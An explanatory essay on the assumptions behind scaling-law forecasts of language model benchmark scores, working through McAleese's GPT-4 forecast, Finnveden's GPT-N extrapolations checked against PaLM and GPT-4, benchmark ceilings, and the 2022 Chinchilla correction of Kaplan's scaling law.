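# The assumptions behind scaling-law forecasts of language model capability, and where they fail

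## How a forecast gets from computing power to a test score, and what it assumes

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by having it predict each next word in an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They can usually afford to do each of the largest training runs only once, so they want to know beforehand how good the resulting model will be. People outside the companies who forecast AI progress want to know this too, and computing power is a convenient starting point for them because they can estimate it from budgets and hardware.

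A scaling-law forecast predicts a test score from computing power in two steps. First, a formula fitted to smaller training runs converts computing power into loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Then a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts that loss into a test score. The simplest version of this method makes four assumptions, which can fail separately, in different directions and by very different amounts.

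### Loss, tokens, parameters and compute

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages roughly 1.4 tokens. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Cross-entropy loss, the figure usually quoted, is the average of these losses over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 7.4 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.69 to about 1 in 5.4.

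No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary writing, because a sentence that begins "The train was late, so she" can continue in many ways, and the words so far don't determine which. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the lowest achievable loss the irreducible loss, and the part of a model's loss above it the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss can shrink with a bigger model or more data.

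A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, measured in FLOP. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND. DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

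A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Forecasters have often used MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on it, and human experts average about 90%.

### The power law and its floor

In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor divides the output by a fixed factor, however large the input is. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss follows a power law in each of model size, data and compute, when the other two do not limit it. Their exponent for model size was 0.076, which means that doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and the exponent gives its steepness.

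Their simplest formulas had no floor, though Kaplan and colleagues did remark that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Henighan and colleagues put the floor in:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here x is the model size, the data or the compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, x₀ sets the scale and α is the exponent. The term to the right of L∞ is the reducible loss, the only part that follows a power law. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) calculates that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource. Exponents for language are small, so this factor is large. It is about a hundred when α is 0.15 and about a thousand when α is 0.10.

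Most later forecasts use a version with two inputs, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The second is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. Enlarging only the model shrinks the second term without changing the third, so increasing just one of the two soon brings diminishing returns.

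### From a budget to a score

Stephen McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), a post from the month before OpenAI released GPT-4, goes through the whole procedure, starting with a compute budget. McAleese guessed that training would use 2,000 to 15,000 graphics processors for one to six months, which gave a median estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The forecaster must then split the compute budget between model size and training data. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on with the same compute. The loss is lowest where a one per cent increase in either size or data would reduce it by the same amount, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that this happens at about 20 tokens per parameter. McAleese chose 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which is close to that ratio.

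*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use a model may well prefer a smaller one, which is cheaper to run, and train it for longer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula above, its reducible loss is about 0.26, only slightly higher than the 0.24 that the same compute would give at 20 tokens per parameter.

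With N and D in hand, the third step is arithmetic. McAleese's numbers give a loss of 1.87.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* points out that scaling laws do not directly predict how a model does on a test, so the last step, from loss to score, needs a different kind of evidence. McAleese took five earlier models with published MMLU scores, computed each one's loss from its size and data, and drew a straight line through the five points. At a loss of 1.87, the line gives a score of about 79%.

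Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) gives a practical reason to plot test scores against loss rather than model size or compute. The eight models in OpenAI's GPT-3 study all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for their size. The small models were therefore disproportionately good, and a plot against size would understate the gains from scaling up. Loss puts models on one scale even when they divide compute differently between size and training data. Using loss requires the extra assumption, which Finnveden calls crucial, that two models with the same loss do about equally well on the test, whether they reached that loss by being large or by training on a lot of data.

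The relationship in this last step can be nonlinear. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional recipe as a power law from compute to loss, followed by a sigmoid. This S-shaped curve is flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum score.

### The four assumptions

After GPT-4 came out, McAleese wrote a *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (2023), which lists what the forecast had taken for granted. With a small widening of the third item to cover forecasts like Finnveden's, these are the assumptions of the method in its simplest form:

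1. The fitted scaling law predicts the new model's loss accurately.
2. Loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute.
3. Benchmark scores move in a straight line with loss, or more usually with its logarithm.
4. Training methods do not improve between the models behind the fit and the model in the forecast.

The first two assumptions are distinct, though they sound alike. The first concerns whether the values of the floor, scale factors and exponents are right, and whether they carry over to the model in question. The second concerns whether a power law with a floor is the right kind of curve to fit.

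A formula's shape and its fitted coefficients can each be wrong independently of the other. The formula above has a sound shape but doubtful coefficients. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published values. The example below uses these values only for illustration. Coefficients can also be right for one family of models and wrong for the next. Scaling laws "only apply to the training distribution" used to fit them, write Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, so a law fitted on one mixture of web pages may be wrong for a model trained mostly on code. Kaplan and colleagues add that their constants depend on how text is split into tokens.

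A forecast can also fail because its curve has the wrong shape. The curve may fit every small run well, yet results may bend away from it somewhere beyond the largest of those runs. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as a constant slope over a finite interval, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. More small training runs help estimate the numbers that define the curve if its shape is right, but otherwise they only fit the wrong curve more exactly. A sign of the wrong shape is that the errors drift as the runs get larger.

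Even if the first curve has the right shape, an error in its exponent matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. An exponent that is off by 0.01 changes the predicted reducible loss by about 2% over a tenfold increase in compute and by about 10% over a ten-thousandfold increase. The effect on the predicted score depends on the second curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested the two-stage method and found that the sigmoid fitted well, but the model to be forecast sat near the curve's steepest point, where small errors in the predicted loss (measured per byte of text) become large errors in accuracy.

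The third assumption also has two parts. Average loss has to contain all the information that matters for the test, and the curve from loss to score has to have the form the forecaster chose. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) separates these two parts for forecasts that use a sigmoid, and the separation also holds for forecasts that use a straight line.

Researchers measure improvement in methods as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. A forecast that leaves out these gains assumes that a FLOP in 2026 improves a model no more than a FLOP did in 2020.

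### Why scores rise with the logarithm of compute

Put the second and third assumptions together and a simple rule falls out. Write R for reducible loss and suppose it follows a power law in compute with exponent γ:

$$R = K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log R = \log K - \gamma \log C$$

Suppose also that the score S goes up in a straight line as log R goes down:

$$S = a - b \log R = (a - b\log K) + b\gamma \log C$$

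Everything in the bracket is constant, so with base-10 logarithms, each tenfold increase in compute adds bγ points to the score, whether the increase is from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. Finnveden plots scores against the logarithm of loss because, apart from a rescaling of the axis, this is the same as plotting them against the logarithm of compute.

The rule works only with the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the floor. Total loss levels off at the floor, so if the test score is a straight-line function of total loss, or of its logarithm, each further tenfold increase in computing power raises the score by less. Kaplan's formulas have no floor, so the two losses are the same, but the difference matters a great deal in the Chinchilla formula, which has one.

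### A worked example

This example uses four compute budgets, each a hundred times the last, with 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so a budget of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP can train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The two penalty terms are 0.16 for model size and 0.28 for data, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.44. The other rows are calculated the same way.

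Suppose the first model scores 40% and the second 60% on a hypothetical benchmark. Its questions require typed answers, so guessing scores 0%. The last two columns extrapolate from these scores, one using a straight line in the logarithm of reducible loss and the other using a sigmoid that runs from 0% to 100%.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Straight line | Sigmoid |
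|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.44 | 2.13 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.22 | 1.91 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.11 | 1.80 | 80% | 77% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 | 100% | 88% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss almost exactly in half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. Each halving adds 20 points to the test score on the straight line.

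If the sigmoid is the true curve, the straight-line forecast is too high by 3 points at the third budget and 12 at the fourth. (The line has to fail somewhere, because another hundredfold increase in computing power would take it to 120%.) But the direction of the error depends on where the known scores lie on the curve. If the first two models had scored 5% and 10%, on the flat lower part of the S, the straight-line forecast would be too low, giving 15% and 20% for the next two models instead of the sigmoid's 19% and 33%.

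The choice of axis matters even more than the choice of curve. A straight line in total loss, the kind McAleese used, passes through the same 40% and 60% and then gives 70% and 75%. No amount of compute can take it above 80%, its value when the loss reaches its floor. Two forecasters could agree on every loss in the table, both say they used a straight line, and still differ by 25 points in the last row.

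We can now change the other assumptions one at a time, while still assuming that the true relation between loss and score is a straight line in log reducible loss.

A forecast can fail because one of its numbers is wrong. For example, the true exponent beyond the second budget might be 0.10 instead of 0.15, perhaps because the larger models train on a different mixture of text. Gains per hundredfold increase in computing power are proportional to the exponent, so they would drop from 20 points to about 13. The scores would then be 73% and 87%, which are 7 and 13 points below the original forecast.

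A shortage of data causes larger errors in the forecast. Suppose the world has only the 2 trillion tokens that the second model used, and that each can be used only once in training. All further compute then has to go into size. At 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP the model has 10 trillion parameters, its size penalty is close to zero, and its data penalty remains at 0.15. It scores 69%, which is 11 points below the original forecast. Another hundredfold increase in compute adds barely 2 points, leaving the score 29 points below the forecast, and no amount of compute raises it above 72%. The power law in compute fails here because it holds only while size and data can grow together, though the formula in N and D still holds. In practice developers can reuse text, with diminishing gains, so the limit would be less strict than this.

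Better methods have the opposite effect, making the forecast too low. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and the third model comes two years after the second. (The threefold rate is also invented; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about fivefold a year for Meta's LLaMA models, with an interval from twofold to tenfold.) The third model's 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP then achieve as much as nine times that number would with the second model's methods. Since a tenfold increase adds 10 points, a ninefold increase adds a little less, and the model scores nearly 90%, which is 9 to 10 points above the original forecast of 80%. On the sigmoid, the same improvement adds only about 6 points because the curve has begun to flatten.

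Errors in opposite directions can hide each other. With both the smaller exponent and the ninefold gain in methods, the third model scores just under 80%, almost exactly the original forecast, even though two of the forecast's four assumptions were badly wrong.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, about 7 points above McAleese's forecast of 79%. The retrospective suggests that the forecast's neglect of advances in methods could explain the gap. It also reports that GPT-4 was probably trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the original guess. Using that figure in the same formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, and the same line fitted to the same five models gives a forecast of about 87%. The compute error is therefore enough to account for the whole shortfall. But GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, and it is unlikely that better methods added nothing to its score in that time. Another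 error probably pushed the forecast up and offset their effect, perhaps in the line, which was fitted to only five points.

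## A 2020 projection of GPT-3's test scores, checked against later models

McAleese's forecast for GPT-4 covered a single test and relied on a line through five points. Lukas Finnveden's 2020 forecast can be checked more thoroughly because it covers more than twenty benchmarks. Finnveden compared it with the scores of Google's PaLM in 2022 and with those of PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. Each time, the new models' scores were close to the curves on average. This is odd, because some of the assumptions behind the curves were false, as Finnveden knew by then.

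### Eight models and eleven kinds of task

The data came from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which gave scores for eight models of different sizes. The largest was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Finnveden used the "few-shot" results, where OpenAI put solved examples in the prompt before each question. The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic.

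Raw scores on such different tests are hard to compare. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options and nothing on a translation test. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden therefore rescaled every score so that chance became 0 and the best achievable result became 1:

$$s = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

Finnveden's maximum scores were partly guesswork. Where a human score existed, the maximum was about 5% above it. Translation had no good figure, so Finnveden chose 55 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The average then weighted each category equally. Weighting each benchmark equally would have given extra weight to arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks and whose scores had just risen sharply.

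Finnveden plotted these scores against the logarithm of loss rather than against model size, because the small models had more training text relative to their size, which would have distorted the trend. With three exceptions, Finnveden fitted each category with a straight line and with a sigmoid that ran from 0% to 100% and was steepest at 50%. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, and used the sigmoids as the median guess. But the points still looked quite straight, so the sigmoids seemed more likely to be too low than too high. Arithmetic, word scrambling, and ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models, had no straight line because their trends were clearly curved. ANLI had no sigmoid either, because scores had barely begun to improve even with GPT-3.

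### Putting a price on lower loss

The next step was to work out how much compute a given loss would cost. Kaplan and colleagues had published two laws that could answer this. One gives the lowest loss for a compute budget when text is unlimited. The other gives the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens until it stops improving:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

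Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the exponents α_N and α_D are about 0.076 and 0.103. The two laws contradict each other beyond roughly a trillion parameters, where the first law gives a compute budget too small for even one pass through the text that the second law requires.

Finnveden chose the second law and assumed that such large models would need only one pass over the data, using the usual 6ND of compute. Reaching a given loss with the least compute then requires increasing the data in proportion to N^0.74, so compute grows as N^1.74. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%.

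These estimates were rough. GPT-3 had used about six times the compute that the scaling law gives for a model with its loss, and a different set of constants from the same paper would raise the estimates by a factor of two to five.

### What Finnveden assumed and predicted

Finnveden defended the assumption that loss is a good proxy for test performance, hoping that deviations on individual benchmarks would average out. The forecast did not require all tasks to improve at the same rate.

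The power-law assumption was less secure. The formula above has no floor, though Finnveden knew that loss must eventually level off. The appendix suggests this might not matter much, because scores would probably follow the reducible loss and keep improving with compute much as before, even if total loss began to flatten. That was a conjecture, and scores from eight models with losses well above the floor couldn't confirm or refute it.

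Better training methods were left out of the curves, then brought back as a correction at the end.

GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Finnveden thought that near-maximum scores on these benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times as much were enough, and thought such scores were more likely than not with 100,000 to 1 million times as much (3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP).

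Finnveden would not have been surprised if methods became 10 to 100 times as efficient within five years, but text might run short in the same period. Taking both into account, Finnveden lowered the estimate by only about one order of magnitude.

### PaLM in 2022

PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. Google hadn't published a comparable loss, so Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, inferred one from the model's size and data. The sigmoids were still fitted only to the GPT-3 models, so this is the cleanest test of the original projection.

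PaLM's average score was right on trend, but several categories were not. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and made large gains on ANLI. Common sense and reading comprehension were on trend. PaLM fell short on question answering, on choosing or completing the end of a passage, and on Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden didn't rely much on the average because it depended on an arbitrary choice of weights. The curve also assumed no improvement in methods, so two years of better methods should have put PaLM above it, and a score on the curve looked more like a slight shortfall.

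By then, Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that Kaplan's recipe divided compute badly between model size and data. This error had little effect on the forecast for PaLM, because Google had trained PaLM on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to GPT-3's 1.7 and to what the old laws recommended. As a reader pointed out under Finnveden's post, models trained in Kaplan's way do scale as Kaplan's curves predict, but they use more compute than they need to. PaLM's result can therefore be explained without a second error that offset Kaplan's.

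### PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023

For the next check, Finnveden had to use a new scaling law. One reader had overlaid the old and new curves and estimated that performance once expected at 10²⁷ FLOP might now take only 10²⁵. Finnveden rejected this method because the 2020 projection had already assumed faster growth in data than the old curve on that graph, and because the losses in the two papers were not comparable, since the papers used different text and split it into tokens differently.

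Finnveden (2023), in *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, translated each GPT-3 model's loss into the smallest model size and amount of text that would produce it under Kaplan's law, then put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula instead of the real sizes and token counts. Using the real figures would probably have made the small models look too good, because OpenAI's training settings were unlikely to have made full use of the text. The choice changed the equivalent compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3. Switching to the Chinchilla law also reduced the compute needed to reach high scores in the projection, even before any new models were added, because it predicts a lower loss from the same compute.

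PaLM 2 turned out to be a poor test, because nobody outside Google knew its compute. A leak reported by CNBC gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, or 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finnveden considered values from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. At the bottom of that range PaLM 2 was slightly above the average trend, and at the top it was slightly below. (Google had also published scores with one solved example per prompt instead of several, so Finnveden compared it with the one-example scores of the older models.)

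OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute. Finnveden used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that OpenAI had split this compute between model size and training data according to the Chinchilla scaling laws. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from hardware and training time, and marks its estimate as low-precision.

Only four of the original benchmarks appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC consists of grade-school science questions, and the scores here are for its harder "Challenge" set. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and in WinoGrande, it identifies what a pronoun refers to. DROP requires reading a passage and often doing arithmetic with the numbers in it. It is scored by F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores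 from 2020 with GPT-4's scores and those of Claude 3 Opus, published a year after GPT-4's in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024).

| Benchmark | GPT-4 against the trend | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | above | 51.5 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| HellaSwag | as expected | 79.3 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| WinoGrande | below | 77.7 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| DROP | below | 36.5 | 80.9 | 83.1 |

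GPT-4's average on the four benchmarks was again on trend. Finnveden thought this might mean it was slightly under trend, since better methods and fine-tuning should have made GPT-4 stronger than its compute alone implied. Fine-tuning is probably irrelevant here, because OpenAI ran these benchmarks on the base model, before post-training, but better pretraining methods should still have helped.

This was no longer quite a test of the 2020 forecast, because Finnveden had switched the curves to the Chinchilla scaling law and refitted them with PaLM included. The refitted curves therefore had to extrapolate only about one order of magnitude past the last known model.

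### Did errors cancel?

With the Kaplan law removed, the most clearly false assumption in the GPT-4 check was that methods had not changed. A rough calculation shows how much difference this error should have made.

If the maximum on all four tests is 100%, the rescaled scores average about 50% for GPT-3 and 86% for GPT-4. On a sigmoid through those two points, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of points won to points missed by about two and a half. Finnveden's guess of a 10- to 100-fold gain in five years scales down to roughly 4- to 14-fold over the 34 months between the two models. Multiplying GPT-4's compute by this gain raises the forecast from 86% to between 91% and 95%.

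The missing gain is therefore worth five to eight points. Epoch AI tested similar sigmoid forecasts on two large collections of tasks and found an average error of 6 points when extrapolating by one order of magnitude. An average of only four tests is likely to be noisier. GPT-4 may have landed on the curve because an opposite error of five to eight points elsewhere in the forecast offset the missing gain, or simply by chance.

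There is better evidence of cancellation in the ARC score. OpenAI scored GPT-3 by giving it each possible answer separately and taking the one it rated most likely. For GPT-4, OpenAI showed all the answers together and asked for a letter. The difference matters a lot for a question like "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", which makes little sense without the alternatives. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) estimated that 31% of the ARC Challenge questions are hard to answer without seeing the other options. Showing them raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 64% to 93% and that of DeepSeek V2 from 70% to 92%.

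A change of that size is enough to explain why GPT-4 beat the ARC curve. If the new format raised GPT-4's score by the same 22 points as DeepSeek V2's, the average of the four rescaled scores would have been about 7 points lower without it, and Finnveden would have reported a clear shortfall. The format's effect on GPT-4 is unknown, and it may also have raised or lowered scores on the other multiple-choice tests. Still, this looks like a case of cancellation, in which an easier format on one test made up for weak results on WinoGrande and DROP. None of the four assumptions covers this, because they all presuppose that the old and new scores measure the same thing.

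If that is right, the curves overestimated GPT-4's score by several points even before any allowance for better methods, perhaps partly because the assumed maximum was out of reach. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, and checked a sample against human labels. The official answer was wrong in 1.1% of the questions, and 8.0% had more than one correct option. A perfect reader who picked at random between two correct options would lose about 5 points from these flaws combined. The highest achievable score is therefore near 95%, about what GPT-4 scored (95.3%), whereas Finnveden assumed a maximum of human performance plus 5%, or nearly 100%.

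### How much the four tests could show

The forecast may have passed because the test was too easy, rather than because its errors cancelled out. Near the top of a sigmoid, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. An improvement that doubles the ratio of points won to points missed raises a model's score from 50% to 67%, but from 94% to only 97%. GPT-4's rescaled scores on ARC and HellaSwag were both around 94% or 95%. Even if the forecast had underestimated GPT-4's effective compute many times over, the error would hardly have shown in those two scores.

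But the four benchmarks were far from saturated when the forecast began. GPT-3 got barely half of the ARC questions right and scored 36.5 on DROP. The forecast had to predict an average rise of about 36 rescaled points, and anyone who expected scaling to stall soon after GPT-3 would have been badly wrong. The check was therefore a decent test of whether progress would continue. It was a poor test of whether progress would be faster than forecast, which is the error that ignoring better methods should produce.

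HellaSwag is also a weak test because models can often choose the right ending without reading the scene. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the scene and left only the possible endings, about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. Two models with 32 billion parameters still got 62% and 65% right, compared with 25% for guessing. An early language model wrote the wrong endings, so much of a HellaSwag score seems to reflect how well a model spots clumsy machine-written text. This skill may improve very predictably as loss falls, because recognising natural text is close to what pretraining teaches, but that improvement may not be much of a guide to performance on harder tasks.

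### When the benchmarks reached their ceilings

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. They use "stagnation" for scores that cluster below a ceiling that future models could still raise. By their measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

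ARC and HellaSwag scores effectively reached their ceilings in March 2023 with GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute (1.8 orders of magnitude). A year later, Claude 3 Opus scored a tenth of a point higher on each. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3 Opus's compute from benchmark scores, so using that estimate to relate compute to scores would be circular. More compute didn't guarantee the last few points. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored only 87.8% on HellaSwag in Anthropic's comparison.

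Models still had room to improve on the other two benchmarks. In March 2024, the best scores in that comparison were 88.5% on WinoGrande and 83.1 on DROP. Five of the models scored between 78.9 and 83.1 on DROP, but this is better described as stagnation than saturation, because a system built specially for DROP had already reached 88.4 before GPT-4 came out.

Finnveden had expected near-maximum scores to take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Scores on ARC and HellaSwag had reached their ceilings almost two years earlier. The larger budgets in the forecast, five to six orders of magnitude above GPT-3, are about what Epoch AI thought the electricity supply might allow by 2030.

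HellaSwag scores reached their ceiling with less than a tenth of the minimum compute Finnveden had in mind, so the forecast was too low. Scores on WinoGrande and DROP were still below their maximum at GPT-4's scale, as Finnveden had expected. Whether the forecast held for ARC depends on how the test is given. With all the answer options shown together, DeepSeek V2 scored 92%, though it was trained with only about three times GPT-3's compute. With each answer scored separately, as in the data behind the 2020 curves, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64%, though it was trained with twenty times GPT-3's compute.

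## The 2022 correction of the first scaling law

In 2022, a group at DeepMind found that the Kaplan formulas behind Finnveden's 2020 projection put too much of a compute budget into parameters and too little into text. This was mainly a failure of the first assumption, that the fitted law is accurate. The error made some forecasts too pessimistic and others far too optimistic.

### Two sets of experiments

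Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. Nearly all the runs used the same settings and were planned to last 250,000 updates, each on a batch of about half a million tokens. To find the best model size for a smaller budget, they looked at the training curves partway through and picked the model with the lowest loss at that amount of compute. The best size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for data. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text.

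Developers followed the first scaling law and made models larger without adding much training data. Gopher, which DeepMind trained before Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues worked with larger models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained each size for four different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, they plotted loss against model size and took the lowest point of the U-shaped curve as the best size, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted a single formula in N and D to all the runs, which gave 0.46.

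With an exponent of 0.50, parameters and data should each grow by a factor of 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. The two recommendations are fairly close at that scale, but the gap widens as compute grows. For a ten-thousandfold increase, the recommendation under Kaplan's exponent is 830 times the parameters and 12 times the data, compared with 100 times each under Chinchilla's.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

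Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two scaling laws at a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP. For that budget, Kaplan's law gives an optimal model size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gives about 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished training with the lower loss.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its predictions at large scale with Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and deliberately varied collection, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The gains were smaller on common-sense tests, with 1.6 points on HellaSwag and none on PIQA, which covers everyday physics.

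Chinchilla's MMLU result also exceeded a forecast that was not based on scaling laws. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed 63.4% in March 2022.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a more precise stored copy of its parameters, and a slightly different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the optimiser and precision changes on a 680-million-parameter model and found a clear improvement, so some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher did not come from size and data. They also had only these two runs at full scale, so the case for the new exponent rests more on the 400 smaller runs than on this comparison.

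### Why the first study went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does worse if training stops before the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule that lasted 130 billion tokens and took the losses for shorter runs from partway along the training curves. The rate had not fully come down at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had matched the length of the shorter run.

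This explanation accounts for little of the gap. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one factor at a time. The ranges in the table cover two sets of training text.

| Setup, each row building on the one above | Exponent for model size |
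|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.84–0.86 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered on a schedule fitted to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues also got a higher figure, 0.88, from their raw runs. They suspected their batches were too large for small models and applied a correction, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

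The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It uses very little of a large model's compute but can use most of a tiny model's. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models in the reproduction and about 90% for the smallest. This made the smallest models appear up to ten times smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

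Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. That was longer than an ideal training run for some of the small models, so they had to train past their ideal length to finish it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text, which made the amount of text needed seem to grow very slowly with model size.

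The last correction concerns hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. A small model trained at its best compute budget gets only a few hundred updates if each batch contains half a million tokens. When Porian and colleagues chose hyperparameters separately for each model size, they got Chinchilla's exponent, even though they never lowered the learning rate during training.

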